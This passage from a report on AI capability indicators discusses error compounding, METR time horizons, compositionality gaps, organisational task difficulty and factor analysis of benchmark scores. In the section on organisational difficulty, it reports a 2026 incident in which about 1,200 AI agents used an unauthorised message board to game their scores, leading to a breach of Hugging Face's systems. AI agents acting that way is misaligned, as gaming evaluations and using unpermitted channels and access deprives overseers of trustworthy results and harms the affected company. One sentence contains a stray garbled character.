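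Qwen3 models that reason before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier total was wrong. Earlier errors therefore do not inevitably lead language models to make more, and the finding applies less to current systems, most of which reason first. The effect may persist in messier tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20, 33 and 48 per cent resembled this pattern, though deciding whether a step was correct in those tasks is partly subjective.

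The same experimenters also measured how many words the leading models of 2025 could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80 per cent accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If every step was equally hard and no mistake was repaired, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,750 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet one in 1,940. Both would probably have got full marks on a lookup-and-addition test with a few hundred questions.

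Reasoning doesn't remove every effect of task length. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, a starting number and two lists of coefficients. At each step, the model had to multiply the current number by an entry from one list and add an entry from the other. Each of the 100 chains had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps, and the model attempted each version eight times. It got those first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

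Most of this drop came from the longer lists, not from the request for more answers. In a later experiment, Zhao asked for 24 answers each time and changed only the length of the lists. Accuracy was 11.5 percentage points lower with the longer lists, even though the extra entries, which the model did not need, added only 144 tokens (short pieces of text) to the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 31.5 points lower on its first 48 steps when the task had 96 steps, and longer lists explained about half of that drop. Both models are fairly small and were doing one kind of arithmetic, so the size of the effect may not carry over to leading systems. But the results show that p is not always a fixed property of a step, because the same step can be harder inside a longer task.

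### Time horizons

Sums are convenient for experiments, but an indicator has to deal with work that people actually do. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, proposed measuring such work by the time it takes a person. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete a set of tasks and records how long they need. It runs each AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates success to human time t:

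P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here β controls how steeply success falls, and h is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task that the system completes half the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical critique of the method, gives a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025 and 4 minutes for the older GPT-4. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading systems had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster after 2024.

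A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The system has about an even chance of success across tasks of that length, but its chance on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Tasks of the same length evidently differ greatly in what they demand, so a time horizon summarises length, breadth and coordination together.

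Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that something very like pⁿ explained METR's results. If an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for a task, its success rate falls exponentially with the task's length, and the 50 per cent horizon is its half-life. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing one task would have a 25 per cent chance of completing a task twice as long. Under this model, the 80 per cent horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the two horizons were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

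People did better on long tasks than a constant failure rate would predict. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies 6 per cent at 12 hours, but their actual success rate at that length was above 20 per cent. Ord thought people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. He also noted a more mundane explanation, that the figures mixed people of different ability.

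In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord withdrew the hypothesis that AI agents fail at a constant rate during a task. A more flexible curve has a parameter k, which equals 1 if the failure rate is constant and is lower if the rate falls. The estimates of k were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. This suggested that agents became less likely to fail once they got through the early part of a task.

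This conclusion is weaker than it appears, for the reason Ord gave about people. Suppose an agent gets 99 per cent of steps right in half the tasks and 80 per cent in the other half. It will complete 51 per cent of 10-step tasks and 41 per cent of 20-step tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, success would fall to 26 per cent at 20 steps. The agent therefore seems to become more reliable during a task, although its failure rate within each task never changes. It has already failed most of the hard tasks by step 10, so the later successes come almost entirely from the easy ones.

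Zhao proved that this problem is general, since a mixture of tasks that each have a constant failure rate can produce any curve of METR's form with β no greater than 1, and so can some rising failure rates. Running each task several times helps to separate hard tasks from long ones. When Zhao used METR's repeated runs to do this, they gave no evidence of a falling failure rate, and for five leading models in the older data they suggested a rising one. But this interpretation is valid only if the opening of a long task is as easy as a short task of the same length, and Zhao's arithmetic experiment contradicted that. METR's curve can therefore describe which tasks agents finish without explaining why they fail the longer ones.

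The uncertainty matters most to readers who need high reliability. Ord reports that two curves that fit the data about equally well differ by a factor of 20 in the task length they predict at 99 per cent success, so a published 50 per cent horizon is a poor basis for deciding which tasks to leave an AI system to do unsupervised.

METR has also been running out of hard tasks for its measurements. In its May 2026 update, it warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. METR (2026) had reported in March that fixing a mistake in the analysis lowered recent models' 50 per cent horizons by up to 20 per cent, and earlier models' by less. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

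The November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

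METR's June evaluation of Claude Mythos 5 had already shown a similar contrast (METR, 2026). Among 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no previously tested public model had solved. But on an open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise. If deciding what matters is a separate capability, this was a weakness in that capability rather than an integration failure, and an isolated test could in principle have revealed it.

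### The compositionality gap

Integration can fail even when a task has only two steps. In 2022, Press and colleagues asked GPT-3 models questions that required combining two facts, and also asked about each fact separately. The models often answered both separate questions correctly but got the combined question wrong, which the researchers called the compositionality gap.

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) repeated the test on newer models, including Llama 3, OLMo 2, DeepSeek and GPT models, with a wider range of tasks, and found that they still had the gap. The tasks included finding the birth year of a book's author, adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, and giving the Spanish word for the opposite of an English one. If f is the first operation and g the second, the gap is the proportion of examples in which a model gets from x to f(x) and from f(x) to g(f(x)),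 but not from x to g(f(x)).

This measure is attractive because it compares answers example by example. Average scores can hide the gap or suggest one that doesn't exist. Suppose a model is tested on 100 books, and knows who wrote 80 of them and the birth years of 80 of the authors. It may know both facts for between 60 and 80 books, so a combined score of 60 could reflect perfect integration or a serious failure of it. The size of the gap also depends on the denominator. If the model knows both facts for 60 books and misses the combined question for 15 of them, the gap is 15 per cent of all examples but 25 per cent of those on which it could have been expected to succeed. The 25 per cent figure is more informative about integration.

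A two-fact question is short and requires little coordination, so length and coordination probably don't explain the gap. The gap does depend on how the model has to answer. A model that writes down "Mary Shelley" before giving the year has turned one combined question into two simple ones. Similarly, in the lookup-and-addition experiments, models from 2025 could handle at most six words per turn when they answered directly, but many more when they wrote out their reasoning. An indicator that reports a compositionality gap should therefore specify whether the models could reason before answering.

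Combining questions can also lower accuracy when the questions are unrelated. Zhao gave Qwen3-8B lists of separate calculations with all the numbers written out, so that no answer depended on another. The model got the first 24 right in 99.9 per cent of runs when the list had only 24 calculations, and in about 96 per cent when it had 48. Zhao cites similar results from Li and colleagues in 2026, who suspected that models reason less about each question when given many. Such a drop occurs because the model divides its attention among more questions, not because it fails to coordinate them.

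### Isolating an integration failure

The most direct method is to test each subtask alone, multiply the success rates and compare the product with the success rate on the full task. If the robot that needs seven functionalities to fetch a mug succeeds at each of them 95 per cent of the time, it should fetch the mug in about 70 per cent of runs (0.95⁷ ≈ 0.70). If it succeeds in 68 per cent, there is little left to explain. If it succeeds in only 40 per cent, the separate scores leave a 30-point shortfall unexplained, and statistical models can include a separate term for this shortfall.

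The comparison is only fair if the separate tests resemble the conditions in which the robot uses each functionality. It also assumes that failures are independent, but they will probably cluster. In a dim kitchen, for example, the robot may both misread the mug and lose its way. When failures occur in the same runs, more of the other runs are free of mistakes, so overall success is higher than the product. A result well below the product is therefore strong evidence of an integration failure, while a result equal to it is weaker evidence that there isn't one.

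In Zhao's results, Qwen3-8B completed 24 steps correctly in 87 per cent of runs. If a 48-step task were just two 24-step tasks in a row, the model should have succeeded in about 76 per cent of runs (0.87² ≈ 0.76). The published results imply that it got all 48 steps right in at most 22 per cent, a difference too large for noise to plausibly explain.

An evaluator can also supply a correct intermediate result and let the system continue from there. Zhao gave the model the true value after step 24 and asked for steps 25 to 48 as a new task. The model's failure rate on each group of six steps fell to between 1.4 and 4.6 per cent, about the level of an ordinary 24-step task. So the model had failed more often on the later steps because they came at the end of a long run, not because they were intrinsically harder.

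However, restarting shortens the lists, removes the model's earlier reasoning and ensures a correct starting value all at once, so an evaluator can't tell which of these changes made the difference. To find out, the evaluator has to make them one at a time, as Sinha and colleagues did when they corrected the earlier totals but left the rest of the record in place. Restarting also requires someone to know the right intermediate result, which is easy in arithmetic but difficult in a research project, where there may be several good ways to reach the halfway point.

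Zhao recommends a less demanding precaution for benchmarks that already include repeated runs. Designers can build short and long versions of a task with the same opening and record whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint. If the long version has more failures by then, its extra length is making the shared steps harder.

### Difficulty that comes from the organisation

All these methods assume that one system does a task alone and is given the goal and the materials, but much paid work is not like that. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research institute. None of them, including the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of benchmark results, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

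One possible reason for such results is organisational task difficulty, a term from *Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026). Technical difficulty is how hard a piece of work is when the objective, the inputs and the authority to act are all given. Organisational difficulty arises when someone has to find, reconcile or obtain them. In the paper's example, a personnel officer must determine employees' service dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the relevant facts may be spread across a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and former employees, and some may conflict or be confidential.

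Technical and organisational difficulty vary independently. Solving a hard engineering problem from a complete specification is technically difficult but organisationally simple, while designing a clinical trial for a new drug is difficult in both ways. Adding people does not necessarily add organisational difficulty. Two employees who must keep adjusting to each other's work need much more coordination than ten who work separately and pool their results.

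Barres and colleagues draw on organisation theory to name six conditions that create this difficulty: how activities depend on one another, where information sits, who may decide, when things must happen, whether people's interests conflict, and whether circumstances change during the work. These conditions create coordination requirements, such as reconciling documents, waiting for an approval or negotiating. Organisations meet these requirements through governance, which includes rules, delegation, monitoring and procedures for referring problems upwards. The challenge for an AI agent is usually to recognise and use existing arrangements rather than invent new ones. For example, an agent that writes an excellent recommendation still fails the task if it skips the required approval.

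Coordination and governance should be kept distinct because a system can be good at one and bad at the other. Barres and colleagues cite an incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 AI agents worked together capably, but did so on an unauthorised message board to try to game their scores. This led to a breach of the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

Few benchmarks test any of the six conditions. Barres and colleagues used a language model to classify 522 prominent benchmarks and found that 118 (23 per cent) claimed to include at least one condition. About half of those included only one. The share is growing, from 1 of the 49 benchmarks published before 2023 to 42 of the 129 published in 2026. METR also designs its tasks to be self-contained, so that they are fair to both people and machines. It likens its human completion times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, not an experienced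 employee who knows the project.

This survey shows that benchmark designers have neglected organisational difficulty, but not that AI systems handle it badly. To test whether they do, evaluators would have to keep the technical work the same and change only its setting. They could give an agent the service-date problem with every fact in one consistent file, then again with the facts scattered among colleagues and one fact confidential. If the agent solves the first version but fails the second, the calculation did not cause the failure.

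## Whether the two kinds of test carry different information

Complex-task tests are expensive to build. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI benchmark of realistic assignments from 44 occupations, based on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that these assignments cost more than $500,000 to produce, compared with less than $1,000 for its own simpler questions about work. If cheaper tests always ranked systems in the same order as complex tasks, an indicator could leave out the complex tasks without losing any information about the ranking.

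Scores on different tests tend to rise and fall together. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) compared 591 language models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73, where 1 means that two sets of scores rise exactly in step and 0 means that they are unrelated. People's scores on different mental tests typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. Part of the difference comes from test length, since luck matters less in a test with thousands of questions. Among the six tests with at most 52 questions, the average correlation was 0.63, which is still higher than the human figure.

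However, a correlation does not depend on how high the scores are. Suppose ten robots differ in how well they identify objects, and each one fetches the right object exactly half as often as it identifies it. The two scores correlate perfectly, so the fetching test adds nothing to the ranking. But someone would have to run the fetching test on at least a few of the robots to learn that they succeed half as often at fetching as at identifying. The objection is therefore a stronger argument against running complex tasks on every system than against running them at all.

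A low correlation can also mislead, because two tests of the same ability can correlate weakly by chance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a near-zero correlation between a programming test and the MMLU-Pro exam. This may be weak evidence that programming is a separate ability, because the analysis accepted pairs of tests with as few as five models in common, and five models can produce almost any correlation by chance.

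### How factor analysis works

Factor analysis starts with a table with one row per AI system and one column per test. The researcher rescales every column to have an average of 0 and the same spread, then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns. The researcher then looks for a small number of unobserved quantities, called factors, that would produce roughly those correlations. A test's loading on a factor measures how closely its scores follow that factor.

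If a single factor is responsible for all the correlations, the correlation between tests i and j is the product of their loadings:

correlation(i, j) = λᵢ × λⱼ.

Suppose an evaluator gives many systems two question-and-answer tests and two complex tasks, and all four load at 0.8 on a single factor. If that factor is all they share, every pair should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If the two tasks actually correlate at 0.80, the factor leaves 0.16 of their correlation unexplained. A second factor that only the tasks load on, at 0.4 each, would account for the difference (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16). The tasks would then share something that the questions don't measure, even though all four tests correlate strongly.

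The calculation doesn't identify the extra factor, which could be integration, experience with software tools or the ability to handle long instructions. Researchers name factors by looking at which tests have high loadings on them, so the names are interpretations.

*AI Cartography* (2026) describes two extreme statistical models. In one, each benchmark measures its own ability and no two benchmarks correlate. In the other, a single ability, the general factor, accounts for everything the benchmarks have in common. Benchmarks correlate positively, which rules out the first model, so the dispute is about whether any correlation remains after accounting for the general factor.

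Researchers can look for this remainder with a structural test or a predictive one. In a structural test, they check whether the complex tasks form their own factor. In a predictive test, they hide the scores on one task and predict them from the other tests, once using a single overall average and once using several factors. If the several factors predict the hidden scores better, the average left out useful information.

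### Four economic benchmarks on one leaderboard

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) is the most direct study of the objection and runs both kinds of check on the same data. The scores came from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from many developers under the same conditions. Its leaderboard listed 548 model configurations on 6 July 2026. A configuration is one model at one setting for how much it reasons. Zhu kept twelve benchmarks and the 421 configurations with enough scores.

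Four of these benchmarks are "economic", meaning they stand in for paid professional work or multi-step work with software tools. They are GDPval, Terminal-Bench v2.1 (tasks done on the command line), τ²-Bench (serving a simulated customer while using tools) and τ³-Banking (handling banking requests under rules in a large set of documents). The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific coding, physics problems, long documents and following instructions.

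The grouping only roughly matches the distinction between complex-task and isolated-capability tests. For example, graduate-level science questions need both knowledge and reasoning. Terminal-Bench Hard, one of the eight benchmarks, consists of command-line work, and Zhu originally planned to group it with the economic benchmarks.

The main results use only the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.79. The economic benchmarks correlated with the others almost as strongly as with one another, which gives some support for dropping the complex tasks.

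#### Adjusting for release date

Zhu extracted three factors, the largest of which accounted for 74.5 per cent of the variation that the benchmarks share. A model's release date explained about half of the variation between models on this factor (R² = 0.505).

Shared improvement over time can make unrelated abilities look like one. In a primary school, children with bigger feet read better, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Among children of the same age, the link mostly disappears. Zhu similarly adjusted for models' release dates by predicting each benchmark score from the release date, subtracting the prediction from the actual score, and repeating the factor analysis on the differences.

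The largest factor's share fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. This drop of 14.9 percentage points was just short of the 15-point threshold that Zhu had set in advance. Its 95 per cent interval ran from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so the data are consistent with no drop. With only one configuration per model, the drop was 24.1 points. The adjustment also removes real progress, since better training is part of why newer models are better. It is most useful to a buyer choosing between models released at about the same time, because knowing that newer models beat older ones doesn't help with that choice.

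#### No separate economic factor

Zhu found no economic factor in the structural test. He方 decided how many factors to keep by parallel analysis, which compares each factor with patterns that arise by chance in random data. A factor's size is its eigenvalue, measured in units of one benchmark, so the eigenvalues for twelve benchmarks add up to 12. Before the date adjustment, the largest eigenvalue was 9.53 and the second was 0.91. Random tables of the same size usually produced a second eigenvalue of up to 1.57, so only one factor passed. Only one passed after the adjustment too.

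This rule is hard to meet for four benchmarks that already have so much in common with the other eight. Even if the four economic benchmarks had correlated perfectly with one another and every other pair had correlated at 0.79, the second eigenvalue would have been only about 0.62, and the rule would have found no economic factor. The adjusted scores presumably correlate less, so the calculation does not apply to them exactly. Still, the negative result is weak evidence against a small difference between the economic benchmarks and the rest.

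Zhu also looked at the three-factor version of the adjusted data, although the rule did not support it. All four economic benchmarks had their highest loadings on the same factor, from 0.50 for τ²-Bench to 1.01 for Terminal-Bench. But a test of factual knowledge that penalises made-up answers had a loading of 0.69 on that factor, higher than two of the economic benchmarks, so the factor doesn't measure only the ability to complete work.

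#### Better prediction from several factors

For the predictive test, Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted it from the other eleven. The predictions were for models that had not been used to fit the equations or estimate the factors. The average of the eleven scores alone explained 77 per cent of the variation in the hidden scores, and three factors explained 81 per cent.

The extra factors reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95 per cent interval 0.019 to 0.055), which is roughly a sixth of the single index's error of about 0.23. Guessing the average score for every model would give an error of about 1. Predictions improved for GDPval, Terminal-Bench and τ³-Banking, but the results were too uncertain to show whether they improved for τ²-Bench.

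These figures come from ridge regression, which predicts a score as a weighted sum and discourages extreme weights. Another linear method, elastic net, gave nearly the same improvement. But with two methods based on decision trees, which sort models into groups by thresholds, the extra factors made predictions worse, by 0.23 and 0.18. The tree methods also predicted less accurately than ridge regression when given only the average, and 96 configurations are few for such flexible methods. The linear result is probably the better guide, though Zhu's plan had not specified which method to rely on.

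The test has limited implications for complex tasks because the eight other benchmarks improved too, by an average of 0.048, which is more than the economic ones did. Several factors seem to describe the whole set of benchmarks better than an average does, so the improvement can't be evidence of something peculiar to economic work.

Zhu's test is also limited because it hid only one economic benchmark at a time and kept the other three among the predictors. In the earlier example, this would mean predicting one complex task from the other complex task as well as the two question-and-answer tests. An indicator builder who wants to save money needs to know how well the question-and-answer tests alone predict complex tasks. Zhu acknowledges that hiding all four economic benchmarks at once would have been a sharper test, but did not run it.

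Used alone, the first factor explained only 11 per cent of the variation in the hidden scores, far less than the simple average did. This is odd for a factor that supposedly dominates the data, and Zhu reports that the estimation method could not determine its direction very precisely. The factor's 74.5 per cent share should therefore be read as approximate, though the comparison with the average does not depend on the first factor alone.

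The prediction errors for individual models are perhaps more useful to an indicator builder than the averages. Zhu's factors explained 88 per cent of the variation in GDPval scores, yet Grok 4.3 with reasoning switched off scored 1.14 standard deviations higher on GDPval than the factors predicted. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Llama 4 Maverick scored lower than predicted. These differences matter to a reader deciding whether to use one of these models for office work, and only the task test could show them.

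### Why studies disagree about the number of factors

Other researchers have found between one and eight factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight, including long-document comprehension and graduate-level reasoning. Kearns used five for the subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles and short reasoning problems. Ilić and Gignac found a general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading.

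| Study | Systems | Tests | How the number was chosen | Factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Balance of fit and simplicity (Hull method) | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Parallel analysis, then a better-fitting model | 1 general, 1 smaller |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | Eigenvalues above 1, and 85% of variation explained | 8 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | Parallel analysis | 5 |
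| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | Parallel analysis | 1 |

Some of the disagreement comes from the rules for deciding how many factors to keep. A rule that adds factors until they explain 85 per cent of the variation will usually keep more factors than a rule that compares each factor with random data. On Zhu's benchmarks, parallel analysis kept one factor, while the BIC, a standard criterion based on how well the model fits, selected four. Neither answer is wrong, because the rules set different standards for how large a factor must be to count.

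Parallel analysis can also give different answers with different numbers of systems. Random tables with 96 rows contain much stronger accidental patterns than random tables with 4,395 rows, so a modest factor could pass in Kearns's data and fail in Zhu's, even if it were equally strong in both. The two studies at the bottom of the table both took their scores from Artificial Analysis, so they are not independent confirmation of a single factor.

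The choice of systems in a sample matters as much as their number. A sample that runs from tiny old models to the newest large ones will show high correlations on almost any set of tests, largely because the models differ in size. Kearns found an average correlation of 0.64 between subtasks, or 0.48 after adjusting for model size. In Ilić and Gignac's data, size correlated with the general factor at 0.54 to 0.62, depending on the measure, and most of the improvement with size came below about 10 billion parameters.

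Zhu uses release dates where those studies used model size, because developers of leading models rarely publish how large those models are. Even small choices about the sample can change the results. When Zhu kept one configuration per model, the first factor's share rose from 74.5 to 90.2 per cent.

The result also depends on the units of the scores. The largest factor in Kearns accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variation when the data were plain percentages. After a transformation that allowed for guessing and for the way scores level off near the maximum, the two largest factors accounted for 41 and 37 per cent. Including model size in the equations hardly changed this. Zhu at first attributed the fall from 72 to 41 per cent to an adjustment for size, and set the 15-point threshold on that basis. Zhu later corrected this explanation but kept the threshold. On Zhu's own data, a similar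 transformation instead raised the largest factor's share, to 91.8 per cent.

The choice of tests limits the result most of all, because factor analysis can't find an ability that no test measures. Burnell and colleagues make this point about their own three factors. Their tests and those used by Ilić and Gignac, Kearns, and Maimon and colleagues consisted of questions, short problems and pieces of text to summarise or continue. None required a system to work through many steps with software tools. All four studies therefore give good evidence on whether reading and reasoning are separate in language models, but they can't show whether complex tasks measure something that reading and reasoning tests miss.

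Strong correlations between tests can hide real differences. Burnell and colleagues found that instruction tuning, extra training in following requests, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) but worse language modelling, the ability to predict the next piece of a text (−0.50). Two tests that respond to the same training in opposite ways are unlikely to measure the same thing. The statistical model fitted the data poorly, as one would expect with 29 systems and 27 tests, but a second method grouped the tests in much the same way.

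Maimon and colleagues' eight factors also do not match the obvious categories of test. Two question-and-answer tests, one on graduate science and one on trivia, loaded on separate factors, while a mathematics test shared a factor with a test of faithful summaries, apparently because both reward exactness. The factors barely changed when the researchers left out 30 per cent of the models at random, but some are weakly supported. For example, no test has a loading above 0.38 on the factor called social and ethical judgement.

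Maimon and colleagues turned their analysis into a check on whether a new benchmark is worth having. One sign that it is redundant is that existing tests explain more than 80 per cent of the variation in its scores. Two tests of whether a film review or sentence is positive were redundant, whereas tests of graduate science and truthfulness added something distinct. By the 80 per cent criterion alone, Zhu's economic benchmarks are borderline on average and GDPval is redundant. But that threshold is a convention, and the remaining 20 per cent of the variation may come from the systems that a buyer most needs to know about.

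### Predicting complex tasks from simpler tests

Zhu's predictions for a complex task could still draw on some results from other complex tasks. Yangjun Ruan and colleagues came closer to excluding such results altogether in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024). They condensed the scores of about 100 public models on standard benchmarks into a few components and used these to predict results on harder tests. They report that simpler benchmarks without agent work could predict how well models such as GPT-4 would do as agents.

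This is the best evidence for the objection, since it concerns the saving that an indicator builder would like to make. But the models covered a very wide range of sizes, which makes it easier to predict which will do better. Kearns also points out that principal component analysis, the method Ruan and colleagues used, treats all the variation in a benchmark as if it came from shared capabilities, so quirks of a particular test, such as the wording of its instructions, get mixed into the estimates. In Kearns's comparison, a method that separates out such quirks predicted unseen subtasks better in 12 of 19 cases, but the average improvement was too small to rule out chance.

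METR's time horizons provide another check. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 179 models. For the models that METR had also tested, this score explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The best individual benchmarks with a reasonable amount of data explained less; a test of graduate science questions, for instance, explained 75 per cent.

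So a general score is a good guide to which models can handle longer tasks. As in Zhu's study, though, some of the tests behind the score were complex. One was SWE-Bench Verified, in which models repair real software, and the score predicted results on it less well than on most other tests. Claude models did better than their general scores predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, a test that involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that developers optimise for different things. If so, a general score will be least informative about the areas where developers' priorities differ.

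Wan and colleagues suggest that task tests may differ from general exams in subject rather than in complexity. They used a language model to write 50 questions for each of 43 occupations in GDPval. Each question was a single request that a worker might put to a chatbot, such as research for a legal brief rather than the brief itself. For each occupation, they ranked ten models by their answers and compared the ranking with GDPval's. The average correlation was 0.67.

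In most comparisons, the occupational questions predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general capability benchmarks did. If this holds up, part of what GDPval measures beyond a general exam is knowledge of the occupation, which a cheap set of questions can also measure. The rest would have to come from the other demands of the full assignment, such as gathering material and turning it into a finished document.

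Ten models are too few to estimate how large each part is. For a single occupation, a correlation of 0.67 across ten models is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.9, and all 43 comparisons used the same ten models. A better experiment would test many systems on the same occupational content in two forms, as separate questions and as a complete assignment. Differences in subject matter then couldn't explain any difference between the rankings.

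### What work samples add in hiring

Employers have long faced the same choice between tests. Wernimont and Campbell preferred samples of the work to signs of an applicant's abilities, but later researchers studied the benefit of using both. They measured incremental validity, which is how much adding one test to another improves the prediction of an outcome.

Studies of hiring tests usually check how well the tests predict job performance, often as rated by supervisors. In 1998, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter reviewed 85 years of this research. They reported that tests of general mental ability correlated with job performance at 0.51, and work samples at 0.54. The two combined correlated with it at 0.63, which is 0.12 higher than the ability test alone.

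The gain depends on how much the two tests overlap. If they correlate with the outcome at r₁ and r₂ and with each other at r₁₂, the best weighted combination correlates with the outcome at R, where

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²).

Schmidt and Hunter's combined validity of 0.63 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38 between ability tests and work samples, so the two are related but far from interchangeable.

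In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimates. Employers can observe job performance only for the people they hire, who differ less from one another than the applicants did, and this makes a test look less useful than it is. Earlier reviewers had corrected for this, but Sackett and colleagues argued that they had often overcorrected, particularly in studies of people who already had the job. The revised estimates were 0.31 for ability tests, 0.33 for work samples and 0.42 for structured interviews.

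The revision lowers the validity of each test but leaves a case for using both. If ability tests and work samples still correlate at 0.38, their combined validity is about 0.39, a gain of 0.08 over the ability test alone. If they correlated at 0.79, like the benchmarks on Zhu's leaderboard, their combined validity would be only 0.34. The gain would then be 0.03, less than half as large.

An employer sees too narrow a range of people, whereas a leaderboard covers too wide a range of models because it includes old and weak ones that nobody would now consider using. Correlations across the whole leaderboard therefore probably exaggerate how similar the tests are for the models that a buyer would actually compare. Zhu tried to correct for this by adjusting for date, but Sackett's revision shows that such corrections can go too far.

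In hiring, Schmidt and Hunter could estimate what a work sample added because they had a separate record of how people did their jobs. Zhu had no such record for AI models and could only measure how well some benchmarks predicted others. A complex-task test might help little in predicting other benchmark scores but a great deal in predicting useful work, or the reverse. Hong's trial of six models on Epoch AI's own work is closer to a record of job performance, but six models are far too few to estimate what either kind of test adds.

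## What double counting is, and which overlaps are harmless

An indicator that combines both kinds of test will measure some abilities more than once. A robot that fetches a mug has to recognise it, so if the indicator also includes an object-recognition test, recognition affects the result twice. Double counting means unintentionally letting the same ability, or the same piece of evidence, add to an indicator more than once. An overlap is not double counting if the builder wants the ability to count more, and some overlaps do no harm.

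### Four ways to count something twice

When an indicator combines the two kinds of test, one form of double counting is almost unavoidable. An ability has its own test and also affects the score on a task, as recognition does in the mug example.

A builder may also use one benchmark result as evidence on two scales. Suppose a model does well on a set of word problems and the builder raises its level for both language and reasoning. A reader will probably take this as two separate signs of progress, but if some of the problems had leaked into the model's training data, both levels would be wrong for the same reason. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (OECD and European Commission Joint Research Centre, 2008) describes a related mistake in checking an index. Most indices of sustainable development include some measure of GDP, so their correlation with GDP is partly a correlation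 of GDP with itself. The handbook recommends removing GDP from the index before running the check.

Two scales can overlap even if they share no tests. If the top level of a language scale requires a system to find the flaw in an argument, and a reasoning scale requires the same, then better reasoning raises the system's level on both scales. The overlap is in the definitions of the levels, so new tests can't remove it. Any set of capability scales can have this problem, including the OECD's nine.

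Finally, a builder can split one task into many items and treat them as independent. For example, judges might ask ten yes-or-no questions about a single attempt to fetch a mug. A robot that misheard the command could fail all ten, although it made only one mistake.

These errors do different kinds of damage. Counting an ability more than once, whether because a complex task also requires it or because definitions overlap, changes its weight in a total. Using the same result on two scales makes them seem to confirm each other independently, even if nobody adds them together. Splitting one task into several scored parts makes a score look more precise than it is.

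### A task that repeats two tested abilities

Suppose an index averages three scores out of 100, from a reasoning test A, a vision test B and a task T. Across the systems tested, the task score behaves like 0.7A + 0.3B. Then

index = (A + B + T) / 3 = (1.7A + 1.3B) / 3 ≈ 0.57A + 0.43B.

The builder gave each test a nominal weight of one third. A ten-point gain in reasoning, including its effect on the task score, raises the index by 5.7 points, while the same gain in vision raises it by 4.3. The effective weights of reasoning and vision are therefore 0.57 and 0.43, which the builder did not choose. If the task had drawn on both abilities equally, the effective weights would have stayed at 0.5 each, so in this index only an uneven overlap shifts the balance.

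A real task won't follow the formula exactly. Let U be the part of the task score that A and B do not predict, so that T = 0.7A + 0.3B + U. U includes integration, any ability that the two tests miss, and luck. Dropping T restores equal weights on A and B but also discards U, which was the main reason for running the task.

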